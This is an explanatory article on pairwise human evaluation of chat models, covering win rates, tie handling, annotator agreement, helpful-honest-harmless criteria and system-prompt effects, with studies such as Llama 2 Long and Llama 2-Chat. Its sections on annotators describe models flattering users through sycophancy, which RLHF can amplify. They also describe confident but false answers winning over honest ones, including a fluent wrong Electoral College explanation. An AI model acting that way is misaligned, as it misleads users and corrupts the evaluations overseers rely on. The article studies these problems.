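# Human pairwise evaluation of long-context and multi-turn chat models

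## What a pairwise human evaluation is, and how one long-context study was run

In a pairwise human evaluation, people read two chat models' answers to the same input and judge which is better. These people are called annotators; some are paid and others are volunteers. A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, and a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Researchers usually want to learn about one of the two models and compare it with the other, called the baseline. After many comparisons, they report a win rate, the share of comparisons that the studied model won. They usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

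*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper introducing Llama 3, describes a simple version of the procedure. Annotators saw two responses from different models and recorded which they preferred. A response rated better or much better than the other counted as a win for its model. Meta reported a separate win rate for each capability in its prompt set and kept the prompts from the teams that built the models so that nobody could tune a model to the test.

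A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including earlier turns, documents and instructions. Developers measure context in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, each about three quarters of an English word. The most context a model can take is its context window. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), a post by a research group that runs public chatbot comparisons, gives windows of 8,000 tokens for MosaicML's MPT-30B-chat, 32,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude. Claude's window holds about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. An annotator may need only a minute to read two answers to a question about a novel, but has no good way to tell which is right without knowing the novel.

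### Why people compare answers

A cheaper method needs no annotator at the time of the test. Someone writes a reference answer once, and a program counts how many words the model's answer shares with it. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from automatic summarisation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) notes that both had tracked human judgement in those fields, but that nobody had tested them thoroughly on dialogue.

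The variant ROUGE-L shows how such a score works. The program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. It divides the sequence's length by the length of the answer to get precision P, and by the length of the reference to get recall R. The score combines the two, most simply as 2PR/(P+R). Suppose the reference is "The board postponed the vote until Thursday". The answer "The board postponed the vote until Friday" is wrong but scores 0.86 because it shares six of the seven words. The answer "Directors will now decide on Thursday" is right but scores 0.15 because it shares only the word "Thursday".

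*A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) points out that many good replies in a conversation have few or no words in common with the reference. The same problem arises with long inputs. For *L-Eval*, a benchmark of questions about long documents, An, Gong and colleagues (2023) had three annotators score seven models' answers to 85 open-ended questions from 1 to 5. They then compared the annotators' ranking of the models with the rankings from automatic scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. ROUGE-L reached 0.5, so it agreed with the annotators on about three pairs in four.

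Much of the disagreement came from answer length. When An and colleagues told each model how many words the reference answer had, tau for ROUGE-L rose to 0.8. On one set of questions, Claude-100k's score on a related word-overlap measure rose from 9.84 to 57.76 once its answers no longer ran 135 words over. Word overlap therefore has some value for ranking models, though seven models are a small sample for a correlation. But real users do not tell a model how long the ideal answer is, and a score that changes by almost 50 points when they do is a poor substitute for a reader's preference. Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025), which describes a later benchmark run on 59 long-context models, reports that ROUGE could not distinguish between models or input lengths.

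All this is a reason to use human readers, but not yet a reason to have them compare answers in pairs, because An and colleagues' annotators scored each answer by itself. Such scores usually use a Likert scale, a short series of ordered grades, and each grade has to keep the same meaning from the first answer to the last. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for pairs because picking the better of two dialogues is easier than giving a number, since the annotator doesn't have to keep a standard consistent. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) describe further problems with grades in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Annotators differ in how generous they are, the first model an annotator sees can affect the grades for the next, and the pool of annotators changes over time, so researchers often have to grade old models again alongside a new one.

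*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) traces the head-to-head format to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and says its weakness is that annotators have little basis for choosing when both answers are good. The work also grows quickly as systems are added, since five systems make ten pairs. A win is only relative, because one of two bad answers can still win.

Smith and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons and single ratings with crowdworkers and found that neither was better in every case. Pairwise comparisons were good at exposing subtle differences between responses. Single ratings did well when two models differed slightly in quality but were otherwise alike, such as models with different numbers of parameters.

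Studies of model judges, language models that stand in for annotators, give some support for showing answers in pairs. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of answer quality in 47 languages, the judges graded more reliably when they saw both answers to a prompt than when they saw one answer and three graded samples. This was true even though they had a detailed five-point rubric, which ought to make a second answer unnecessary. The result is about models, so it applies to people only by analogy.

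### The Llama 2 Long study

One study from Meta is a good example because its design is simple. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, a family of models with a context window of 4,096 tokens. They trained these models on another 400 billion tokens in longer sequences to produce Llama 2 Long, which handles up to 32,768 tokens. They then made a chat version without using any long training examples written by people.

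The study is now dated. Xiong and colleagues presented it at the NAACL conference in June 2024. That December, *LongBench v2* (2024) already described context windows of 128,000 and even a million tokens, the latter about thirty times what Llama 2 Long could take. By April 2025, Hugging Face was writing of "up to millions". The testing method has aged much less. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), on a model for writing very long texts, also relies on three annotators and a win rate.

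Xiong and colleagues' largest chat model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k on seven of the ten long-text datasets in ZeroSCROLLS, which is scored automatically. The researchers did not fully trust these scores, because the summarisation tasks had a single reference summary each and cutting an input to fit the context window could remove the passage that held the answer. So they added a human evaluation, reasoning that people cope better than automatic metrics when many answers are acceptable.

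They used 2,352 examples, an example being one input with its pair of answers. The examples came from two applications:

- In the multi-turn application, the input was a chat history, and the model had to write a coherent next reply.
- In the search application, the input was a search query with a few of the most relevant documents from the same search session, and the model had to answer the query from them.

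The baselines were MPT-30B-chat, GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, Anthropic's Claude-2 and GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues call all four proprietary, but this is wrong for MPT-30B-chat. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists it under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, and Xiong and colleagues count other MPT models as open-source in their benchmark tests. The error does not affect the results, but it matters for repeating the study. A researcher with the weights can run the same MPT-30B-chat again, while the other three models were available only through their companies' services.

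Three different annotators judged each example, for a total of at least 7,056 judgements. Each annotator gave a single preference "in terms of helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness", meaning roughly whether an answer serves the user, avoids misleading and does no damage, so a win can't be traced to any one of the three. For each baseline, Xiong and colleagues averaged the results across examples to get a win rate and computed a 95% confidence interval.

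The Llama 2 Long paper plots the win rates in a chart but gives none of the numbers in the text. The text describes the model as "competitive" with MPT-30B-chat, GPT-3.5-turbo-16k and Claude-2. That sentence omits the fourth baseline, GPT-4, which was the strongest chat model of the time by most measures. On MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored out of 10, LMSYS gave GPT-4 8.99 in June 2023, against 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.39 for MPT-30B-chat. On ZeroSCROLLS, GPT-4 averaged 41.7 and Llama 2 Long 37.7. Readers who remember only "competitive with proprietary models" will overestimate Llama 2 Long.

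"Competitive" is also a loose term, because Xiong and colleagues set no threshold for it. It could describe a narrow win, a draw or a modest loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports more exactly that the win rates of Llama 3 and GPT-4 lay within the margin of error on nearly all capabilities, which a reader can check against the intervals.

### What the description leaves out

Xiong and colleagues don't report the length of the chat histories and documents in their human evaluation, a strange omission for a study of long contexts, though they give a limit of 16,384 tokens for their main automatic tests. A few retrieved documents might come to 2,000 tokens or to 20,000. At 2,000, all the models could read the whole input, and the annotators were comparing fairly ordinary chat answers. At 20,000, MPT-30B-chat could have worked only from a shortened version, and a loss might reflect the missing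 text more than the quality of the model. An and colleagues, by contrast, list the average and maximum length for every task in *L-Eval*, with averages from about 4,000 to about 60,000 tokens.

Xiong and colleagues also do not explain how they divided the 2,352 examples among the four baselines or between the two applications. An even split would leave 588 for each baseline, and a win rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about four points either way, compared with two points if each baseline had all 2,352. The split between applications matters because a model that does well in conversation and badly with documents can have the same overall win rate as one that is mediocre at both.

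A win rate also depends on how the study counts ties, where the annotator judges that neither answer is better. Xiong and colleagues do not mention whether annotators could record a tie or how ties were counted. In one *L-Eval* test, with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4-32k had 76 wins, 56 ties and 60 losses against GPT-3.5-turbo-16k over 192 rounds. An and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, which gives a win rate of 54%. Leaving the ties out gives 56%. Counting only wins but keeping ties in the total gives 40%, which makes GPT-4-32k look like the weaker model although it won more rounds than it lost. *LongWriter-Zero* states that it counts a tie as half a win for each side, and adds that its annotators tended to choose a tie when the differences were subtle, which lowered the model's win rate slightly.

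It is also unclear how the three votes on each example were combined. In the extreme case where two of the three annotators preferred Llama 2 Long to the baseline on every example, its win rate would be 100% under majority rule and 67% if the votes were averaged. The method for calculating the intervals is missing too. A formula that treated all 7,056 votes as independent would make the intervals too narrow, since three people who read the same two answers tend to vote alike.

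The gap that I would most want filled, if the study were run today, is agreement among annotators.

Xiong and colleagues warn that judging long-context answers is hard and generally takes well-trained, skilled annotators, and that even skilled people may struggle with dense texts. They do not describe their own annotators or report how often the three agreed. A win rate near 50% could mean that the annotators agreed on most examples and each model won about half of them, or that they could not tell the answers apart and voted more or less at random. Three annotators choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous on a quarter of the examples, so a unanimity rate well above that would favour the first explanation. Without that rate, a "competitive" result is consistent with either explanation.

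## Asking which answer is more helpful, honest and harmless

Xiong and colleagues asked their annotators for a single vote on which answer was more helpful, honest and harmless. The usual definitions of these three words come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic. The researchers chose the words because they are simple and memorable, but warned that they are also ambiguous and that the best behaviour will be a compromise between the three.

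A helpful model clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can. It asks for missing details, and ideally it steers the user away from a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory replies, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues accept that people and cultures differ on what is harmful.

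An honest model should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. It should also be honest about its own abilities and knowledge. A model does not meet this standard if it has only learned to sound like a modest expert, or if it implies that it can book a flight when it can't.

Accuracy is the only one of these parts that an annotator can really judge from a single pair of answers. An annotator who reads "I'm 80% sure" can't tell from one claim whether the model is right four times in five, or, if it says "I don't know", whether it does know. So even a perfect annotator, judging one pair at a time, judges only part of honesty as Askell and colleagues defined it.

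### Four ways to put the question

Suppose a user writes that they slept badly and asks how to stay awake on a six-hour drive tonight. Answer A gives a full plan, with times for coffee and rest stops, but falsely claims that the driver will be as alert as after a good night's sleep. Answer B says that coffee helps for a while but doesn't replace sleep, notes that the model can't judge how tired the user is, and suggests leaving tomorrow. Answer A does more of what the user asked for, but B is more honest and less likely to lead to a crash.

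Which answer wins depends on how the researchers put the question:

| Way of asking | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| One merged question | A or B, depending on what the annotator cares about most |
| Separate questions on separate inputs | A if the pair is in the helpfulness set, B if it is in the harmlessness set |
| Ranked criteria | B if honesty and harmlessness come first, A if helpfulness does |
| Several dimensions scored side by side | A on helpfulness, B on honesty and harmlessness, nobody overall |

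Xiong and colleagues combined several criteria in one question. So did Askell and colleagues, who typically asked people to pick the most helpful and honest response and left harmlessness out.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the standard example of ranked criteria. It describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on annotators' preferences. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same annotator could therefore have preferred one answer during training and the other in the evaluation, while following the instructions both times.

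In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then compared them on four dimensions and overall. Some of the 28 models ranked quite differently from one dimension to another, which a single merged question would have hidden. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came 2nd for how smoothly it handled the conversation and 12th for trust, ethics and safety.

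Choosing one winner from side-by-side scores still requires a rule for combining them. In the driving example, let helpfulness have weight *w* and the other two criteria share the remaining 1 − *w*. A leads by one point on helpfulness and trails by one point on each of the others, so its overall lead is *w* − (1 − *w*), or 2*w* − 1. A wins if helpfulness counts for more than half, and B wins if it counts for less. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make the general point that when criteria conflict and nobody has stated the trade-off, the criteria do not determine a winner. Anyone who still picks one is adding their own value judgement.

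### How Anthropic collected its votes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked separate questions on separate inputs. They mainly wanted training data, but they also compared finished models through the same kind of interface. Annotators, most of them from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, wrote messages to a language model, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with.

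In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the adversarial task, or red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into harm, for example by asking it to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply, so a vote counts against the reply that receives it. Adversarial conversations also tend to get worse as they go on, which Bai and colleagues came to see as a mistake for training. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 adversarial ones, leaving out ties and the weakest preferences.

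The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for their annotators. Their stated goal was to test training methods, not to prescribe what those words mean, so they mostly let people follow their own intuitions. They selected annotators for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to also be good judges, and did not require anyone to pass a test of agreement.

Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 examples and found that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would have picked the better reply about three times in four. Bai and colleagues suspected that these examples were harder than average, since their models also did worse on them.

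The one instruction annotators got about honesty was that "lying isn't helpful", so they should reward only replies that were also honest. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they did little. Annotators often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, even though a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to catch, since checking it takes one click.

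#### The election example

A preference model is trained to predict which of two answers annotators would choose. Bai and colleagues tried theirs on test pairs Anthropic had written earlier. In one pair, a user asks how the US presidential election works. One reply apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other reports the findings of a supposed Google search, names usa.gov as the source and explains the Electoral College fluently.

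Several of its facts are wrong. It gives each state one elector per member of the House of Representatives, leaving out the two for its senators. It puts the total at 270, which is the number needed to win, when the total is 538. It then sets the winning number at 250, calls this nearly all the electors, and says it causes political gridlock. It correctly states that in 48 states the winner takes every elector, and a reader who recognises that fact may well trust the rest.

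The researchers had labelled the admission of ignorance as the better reply, but the preference model scored the wrong explanation much higher. This was its worst failure on the test. In its other confident failures, it also scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

This is evidence about a model trained on many votes, not about a vote by an annotator. The preference model chose a well-written mistake over a reply that honestly left a blank. Bai and colleagues think this may be partly because people wrote both replies, while the model had seen only replies written by models. It still did well on the test set as a whole, choosing the better reply in 86% of pairs, compared with an average of 75% that another research group had reported for people.

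The label is also open to dispute. "I don't know" is honest only if the model can't answer the question. Current models can explain the Electoral College, so the same reply from one of them would be false as well as useless, and an annotator would be right to vote against it.

### From "annotators prefer A" to "A is more helpful, honest and harmless"

A reader who moves from the vote to the conclusion relies on at least five premises:

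1. The three criteria favour the same answer, or the annotator makes the trade-off that the researchers intended.
2. The annotator understands the criteria as the researchers do.
3. The annotator can detect the differences that matter, such as a false statement.
4. The annotator votes on those differences and not on length, confidence or flattery.
5. The inputs give the models a real chance to be unhelpful, dishonest or harmful.

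**Trade-offs.** In ordinary conversations the criteria conflict less often than the driving example might suggest. Pan and colleagues analysed 30,425 comparisons from a later release of Petrova and colleagues' data. In 78% of them, one model was at least as good as the other on all four dimensions and better on at least one, so no trade-off was needed. (The four dimensions are not the same as helpful, honest and harmless, though they overlap.)

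When inputs are adversarial, a merged question leaves the annotator to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness comes first, which is the most important decision. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness votes did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness votes, as did models trained mainly on harmlessness votes at predicting helpfulness votes. Outsiders often can't find out which priority the researchers intended, either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, notes that OpenAI published an order of priorities for InstructGPT but did not mention one for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

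**Shared meaning.** Pan and colleagues tested this premise with MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. In 2,707 judgements where the criterion scores pointed to a clear winner, the annotator's overall preference contradicted their own scores in only 16 cases (0.6%). When the annotator's scores were replaced with the other three annotators' average scores for the same pair, the overall preference contradicted the scores in 780 cases (29%).

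Annotators seem to vote according to their own views of the criteria, but those views differ. Some of the 0.6% may come from annotators who first decide which answer they like and then fill in matching scores, but the 29% is harder to dismiss.

Some votes may not express a settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked, particularly about values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A win rate for harmlessness could therefore depend quite heavily on which annotators the researchers keep.

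Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of annotators to mark ten types of error in models' answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors did.

This could mean that annotators don't care about factual errors, or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Annotators reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be short and so made fewer claims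 that could be wrong, but they sounded less reliable.

The researchers admit that their own labels are imperfect, and the models are from 2023. I still expect the problem to be worse today, because the errors that remain in a strong model's answers are presumably harder to spot than the errors in 2023 were, and the prose around them is better.

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. They used GPT-4-Turbo to label the answers for 29 properties and estimated how much each property affected the vote. They measured this as the chance that an answer wins if it does better on one property and is equal on the rest, so 50% means the property makes no difference.

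| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate | 52% | 58% |
| Severe | 63% | 76% |

Visitors penalised severe errors but hardly reacted to smaller ones. Long answers were among the three properties they liked most for advice, chat and knowledge questions. They also preferred answers that supported their opinions. They clearly disliked a model admitting its limits, which honesty requires as Askell and colleagues define it. For unsafe requests, the three properties they valued least were politeness, harmlessness and admitting limits.

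Visitors who vote on unsafe requests also made those requests, so that last result is less alarming than it looks. Nobody asked these visitors about honesty or harmlessness, so their votes show what people reward without instructions. Paid annotators with instructions may do better. Li and colleagues also studied only single-turn conversations and relied on GPT-4-Turbo to find the errors. Four of the researchers checked its error labels and agreed with 85% of them.

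A particular worry is that confident wording may mislead annotators. In Hosking and colleagues' data, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. They note that assertiveness may not have raised the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models writing in English are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. If so, an annotator who takes certainty as a sign of truth will tend to misjudge which answer is more accurate.

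The evidence that annotators reward sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who ought to be corrected, is weaker than researchers often suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three sets of human votes, using a model judge that matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test examples. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

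These effects are small, and some of the agreement was deserved. In Bai and colleagues' data, the difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. The results for invalid moral or interpersonal claims are more troubling, and they range from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in Bai and colleagues' data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on the voters, the examples and the instructions, which is a reason not to assume that a finding about Arena visitors also applies to paid annotators.

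A small bias can still matter a great deal once developers train on the votes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. Take questions in which the user holds a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the untrained model's answers that agree with it. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high reward, meaning a high score from the preference model. For light training, the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly

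β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β is the strength of the training. If annotators' bias makes the average reward for agreeing even slightly higher, the model becomes more sycophantic. The effect is largest when the model agrees about half the time, and it almost vanishes when the model nearly always corrects the user. For evaluation, the awkward consequence is that annotators with the same bias will then score the more sycophantic model as an improvement.

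Annotators can't compare two models on harmlessness if neither had a chance to do harm. Petrova and colleagues let people choose their own topics, and 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of the overall comparisons. They conclude that judging safety requires scenarios designed to test it. Xiong and colleagues don't mention any adversarial inputs, so harmlessness probably decided few of their votes.

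A model's general ability may not predict how well it handles adversarial inputs. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared four sizes of Llama 2 Chat with GPT-3.5. At least three annotators judged each of 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared the human scores with the models' results on 160 automatic benchmarks. In most areas, models that did better on the benchmarks also did better with annotators, but in safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty they mostly did worse.

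They suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. The result could also be due to chance. With only four models, a random ranking would exactly reverse a given benchmark's ranking one time in 24. Using 160 benchmarks doesn't help much, because many of them probably rank the four models in the same order, by size. I would treat the result as a good reason to report adversarial inputs separately, but not as a law about larger models.

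### What better instructions and separate tests can repair

A defender of human evaluation can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from people who had vague instructions, or none, and little reason to check anything. Researchers can give evaluators clearer instructions and more reason to check.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The annotators all had at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and they saw a reference answer next to the two anonymous responses. They judged correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. They could also record a tie or mark both responses as bad.

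An annotator with a reference answer would have little trouble judging the election example. But somebody has to write that answer, and many requests, including the driving question, have no single right answer.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also helps, though the measured gain is modest. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they made a single combined judgement. Both questions can be asked about the same pair of answers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) does this, recording a helpfulness preference and a harmlessness preference for each pair, which shows directly where the two conflict.

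But asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that belonged to a different question. The mismatch didn't affect the answer's factual accuracy, and annotators had instructions to judge facts in absolute terms, but they still marked it down for factual errors. Apparently they decided that the answer was bad and then found faults to match. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators would reduce the problem without removing it.

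Honesty is better measured by checking the answers than by asking evaluators which one they prefer. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, evaluators gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true", without knowing which model had written it. They consulted a reliable source where there was one. The researchers had assigned each label a truth score in advance, such as 0.9 for "mostly true", and counted an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5.

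Bai and colleagues also thought that methods other than pure human feedback might be better for training honesty. But their larger models scored higher on TruthfulQA after training on annotators' votes, so training on human preferences does not necessarily make a model less truthful.

Calibration and honesty about knowledge each need a separate test. To test calibration, researchers collect many claims with a stated confidence and count how many are true. To test honesty about knowledge, they can rephrase questions to which a model replied "I don't know" and see whether it can answer them.

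Fact-checking an answer about a novel could take hours, but once an annotator has read the conversation or the documents, asking three questions instead of one adds perhaps half a minute. Xiong and colleagues could have asked for a separate judgement on each criterion with little extra annotation time.

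## Making the comparison with a baseline system fair

Besides wording the question, researchers choose the baseline, the instructions for both models, the limit on answer length, the prompts and the design of the annotator's screen. Any of these choices can favour one model, often unintentionally, and can decide the result before anyone votes.

Meta's evaluation of Llama 2-Chat is a good example because Meta described most of its choices, then repeated part of the test with one of those choices changed. Meta released Llama 2-Chat with Llama 2 in July 2023, before Xiong and colleagues extended Llama 2 to longer contexts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared the chat model with five other families of chat models on over 4,000 prompts. These models are now far out of date, but the same problems still arise in comparing models fairly.

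Three annotators saw each pair of answers side by side and judged which was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", so the question again combined several qualities. They chose from seven labels: much better, better or slightly better for either answer, or about the same. Touvron and colleagues then reduced these to wins, ties and losses. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it lost the remaining 32.5%.

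The conditions differed from one baseline to the next:

| Baseline | System prompt | Context limit (tokens) | Single-turn prompts | Multi-turn prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Meta's | 2,000 | 1,917 | 2,256 |
| PaLM (Google) | Meta's | 2,000 | 1,869 | 2,143 |
| Falcon | Meta's | 1,000 | 1,917 | 1,960 |
| Vicuna | Its own | 1,000 | 1,917 | 1,390 |
| MPT | Its own | 1,000 | 1,917 | 1,293 |

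### The baseline and its exact version

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the baseline is. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size, while the larger version won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the first figure would think much better of Llama 2-Chat than one who saw only the second.

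In *Command A* (2025), a report on the model of that name, the AI company Cohere avoids this problem by using five baselines. Command A scored 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 47.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview on the same 350 general prompts, with a tie counted as half a win.

Choosing the strongest available baseline is hard. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says it compared its model with Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro on Chinese writing because Gemini had been the best outside model in the company's own evaluations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 62.7% of the comparisons on everyday writing tasks and Gemini won 34.1%. But on the most difficult writing prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 52.0% to 45.9%. Both the prompts and the baseline changed between these tests, so the figures don't show which change reversed the result.

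A report needs to give the baseline's version as well as its name, because companies change the model behind a name. Touvron and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, OpenAI's 1 March 2023 snapshot of ChatGPT. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, the August version in ChatGPT and the July version in the coding tool Codex. If a researcher had written only "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month, readers would not have known which version was used.

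Old versions of a baseline system can also become unavailable. *QUEST* (2026), a study of an AI agent that researches a question and writes a report, includes a blind ranking by four annotators. The study used newer models for OpenAI's and Google's research agents because the ones used in earlier studies were no longer accessible. Its own agent came third of four, just behind Google's. It might have ranked higher against the older models, but nobody can test this through the companies' current services.

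### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the user's first message. In its prompt, Meta told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, to avoid harmful content, to explain what was wrong with a question that made no sense, and not to give false information. MPT and Vicuna came with their own shorter prompts. Touvron and colleagues had no system prompt for ChatGPT, PaLM or Falcon, so they used Meta's prompt for those models.

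ChatGPT apparently benefited from the system prompt that Meta had written for its own model, even though using that prompt looks unfair to ChatGPT. When Touvron and colleagues repeated the human evaluation with no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and on single-turn prompts from 36% to nearly 49%. The main result, for which ChatGPT had the prompt, was therefore less favorable to Meta.

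The effect was much smaller in conversations. If the second run used the same mix of prompts, an overall win rate of 44% and a single-turn rate of nearly 49% imply a multi-turn rate of about 40%, a rise of four points compared with 13 for single-turn prompts. One plausible reason is that a chat history already shows a model how long and how friendly its replies should be, so a system prompt adds less.

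Both changes are far larger than the sampling error. Touvron and colleagues put the 95% confidence intervals at between 1% and 2%, which fits a margin of about 1.5 points either way for a 36% win rate over 4,173 prompts. The system prompt, a few sentences of instructions, moved the overall result by eight points. A confidence interval doesn't account for changes in the test conditions like this one.

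Removing the system prompt could also change how a reader describes the result. With the prompt, Llama 2-Chat led ChatGPT by 3.5 points, which most people would call close. Touvron and colleagues give the new win rate in their text, but not the new share of ties. If ties stayed at 31.5%, Llama 2-Chat led by 19.5 points without the prompt.

The right version of the test depends on its purpose. Giving both models the same instructions is a good way to compare the models themselves. Someone choosing between two products would learn more if each model had the prompt its developer uses in practice, and a programmer who plans to send no system prompt would want a test without one. Researchers should therefore publish the prompts and, where the budget allows, run the comparison both ways, as Meta did.

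System prompts still affect how current models behave. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports on the model's testing, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without a system prompt. The same model may therefore respond differently to the same request on the website and in a researcher's script, although this finding did not come from a pairwise human test.

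A human test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, and only one answer used stored facts about them. They preferred the personalised answer in 43.3% of comparisons when the instructions told the model to use the facts sparingly, and in 34.6% when the instructions told it to use them wherever possible. The test collected only 821 judgements from 87 people. If the researchers split these evenly among the three sets of instructions they tried, the 8.7-point gap would be only just larger than the sampling error.

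### Sampling settings and length limits

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each token partly at random. The main setting that controls this randomness is the temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Touvron and colleagues describe their human evaluation in detail but don't give the temperature.

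Using one temperature for every model is simple but not necessarily fair. While training Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues generated up to 100 answers to a prompt and looked for the temperature that produced the best one. The best temperature changed as training went on, reaching 1.2 to 1.3 for a later version, so it probably differs between companies' models too.

The modern equivalent is reasoning effort, which sets how much reasoning a model does before it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.7% with reasoning off and 37.7% at maximum effort. A human comparison that names the model but not the effort setting omits a factor that can matter more than which company made the model.

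Even full disclosure doesn't make two studies' win rates comparable if their baseline answers differ. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which uses a model judge, reports a temperature of 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, but warns against comparing its win rates with those in other papers because it changed the baseline answers.

Touvron and colleagues limited both the context and the answer to 1,000 tokens in comparisons with open models, and to 2,000 tokens in comparisons with ChatGPT and PaLM. They note that the lower limit may have hurt Llama 2-Chat, which could handle about 4,000 tokens. An answer limit of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, is plenty for advice on eye strain but would cut off a long story, and annotators are likely to mark down a story without an ending.

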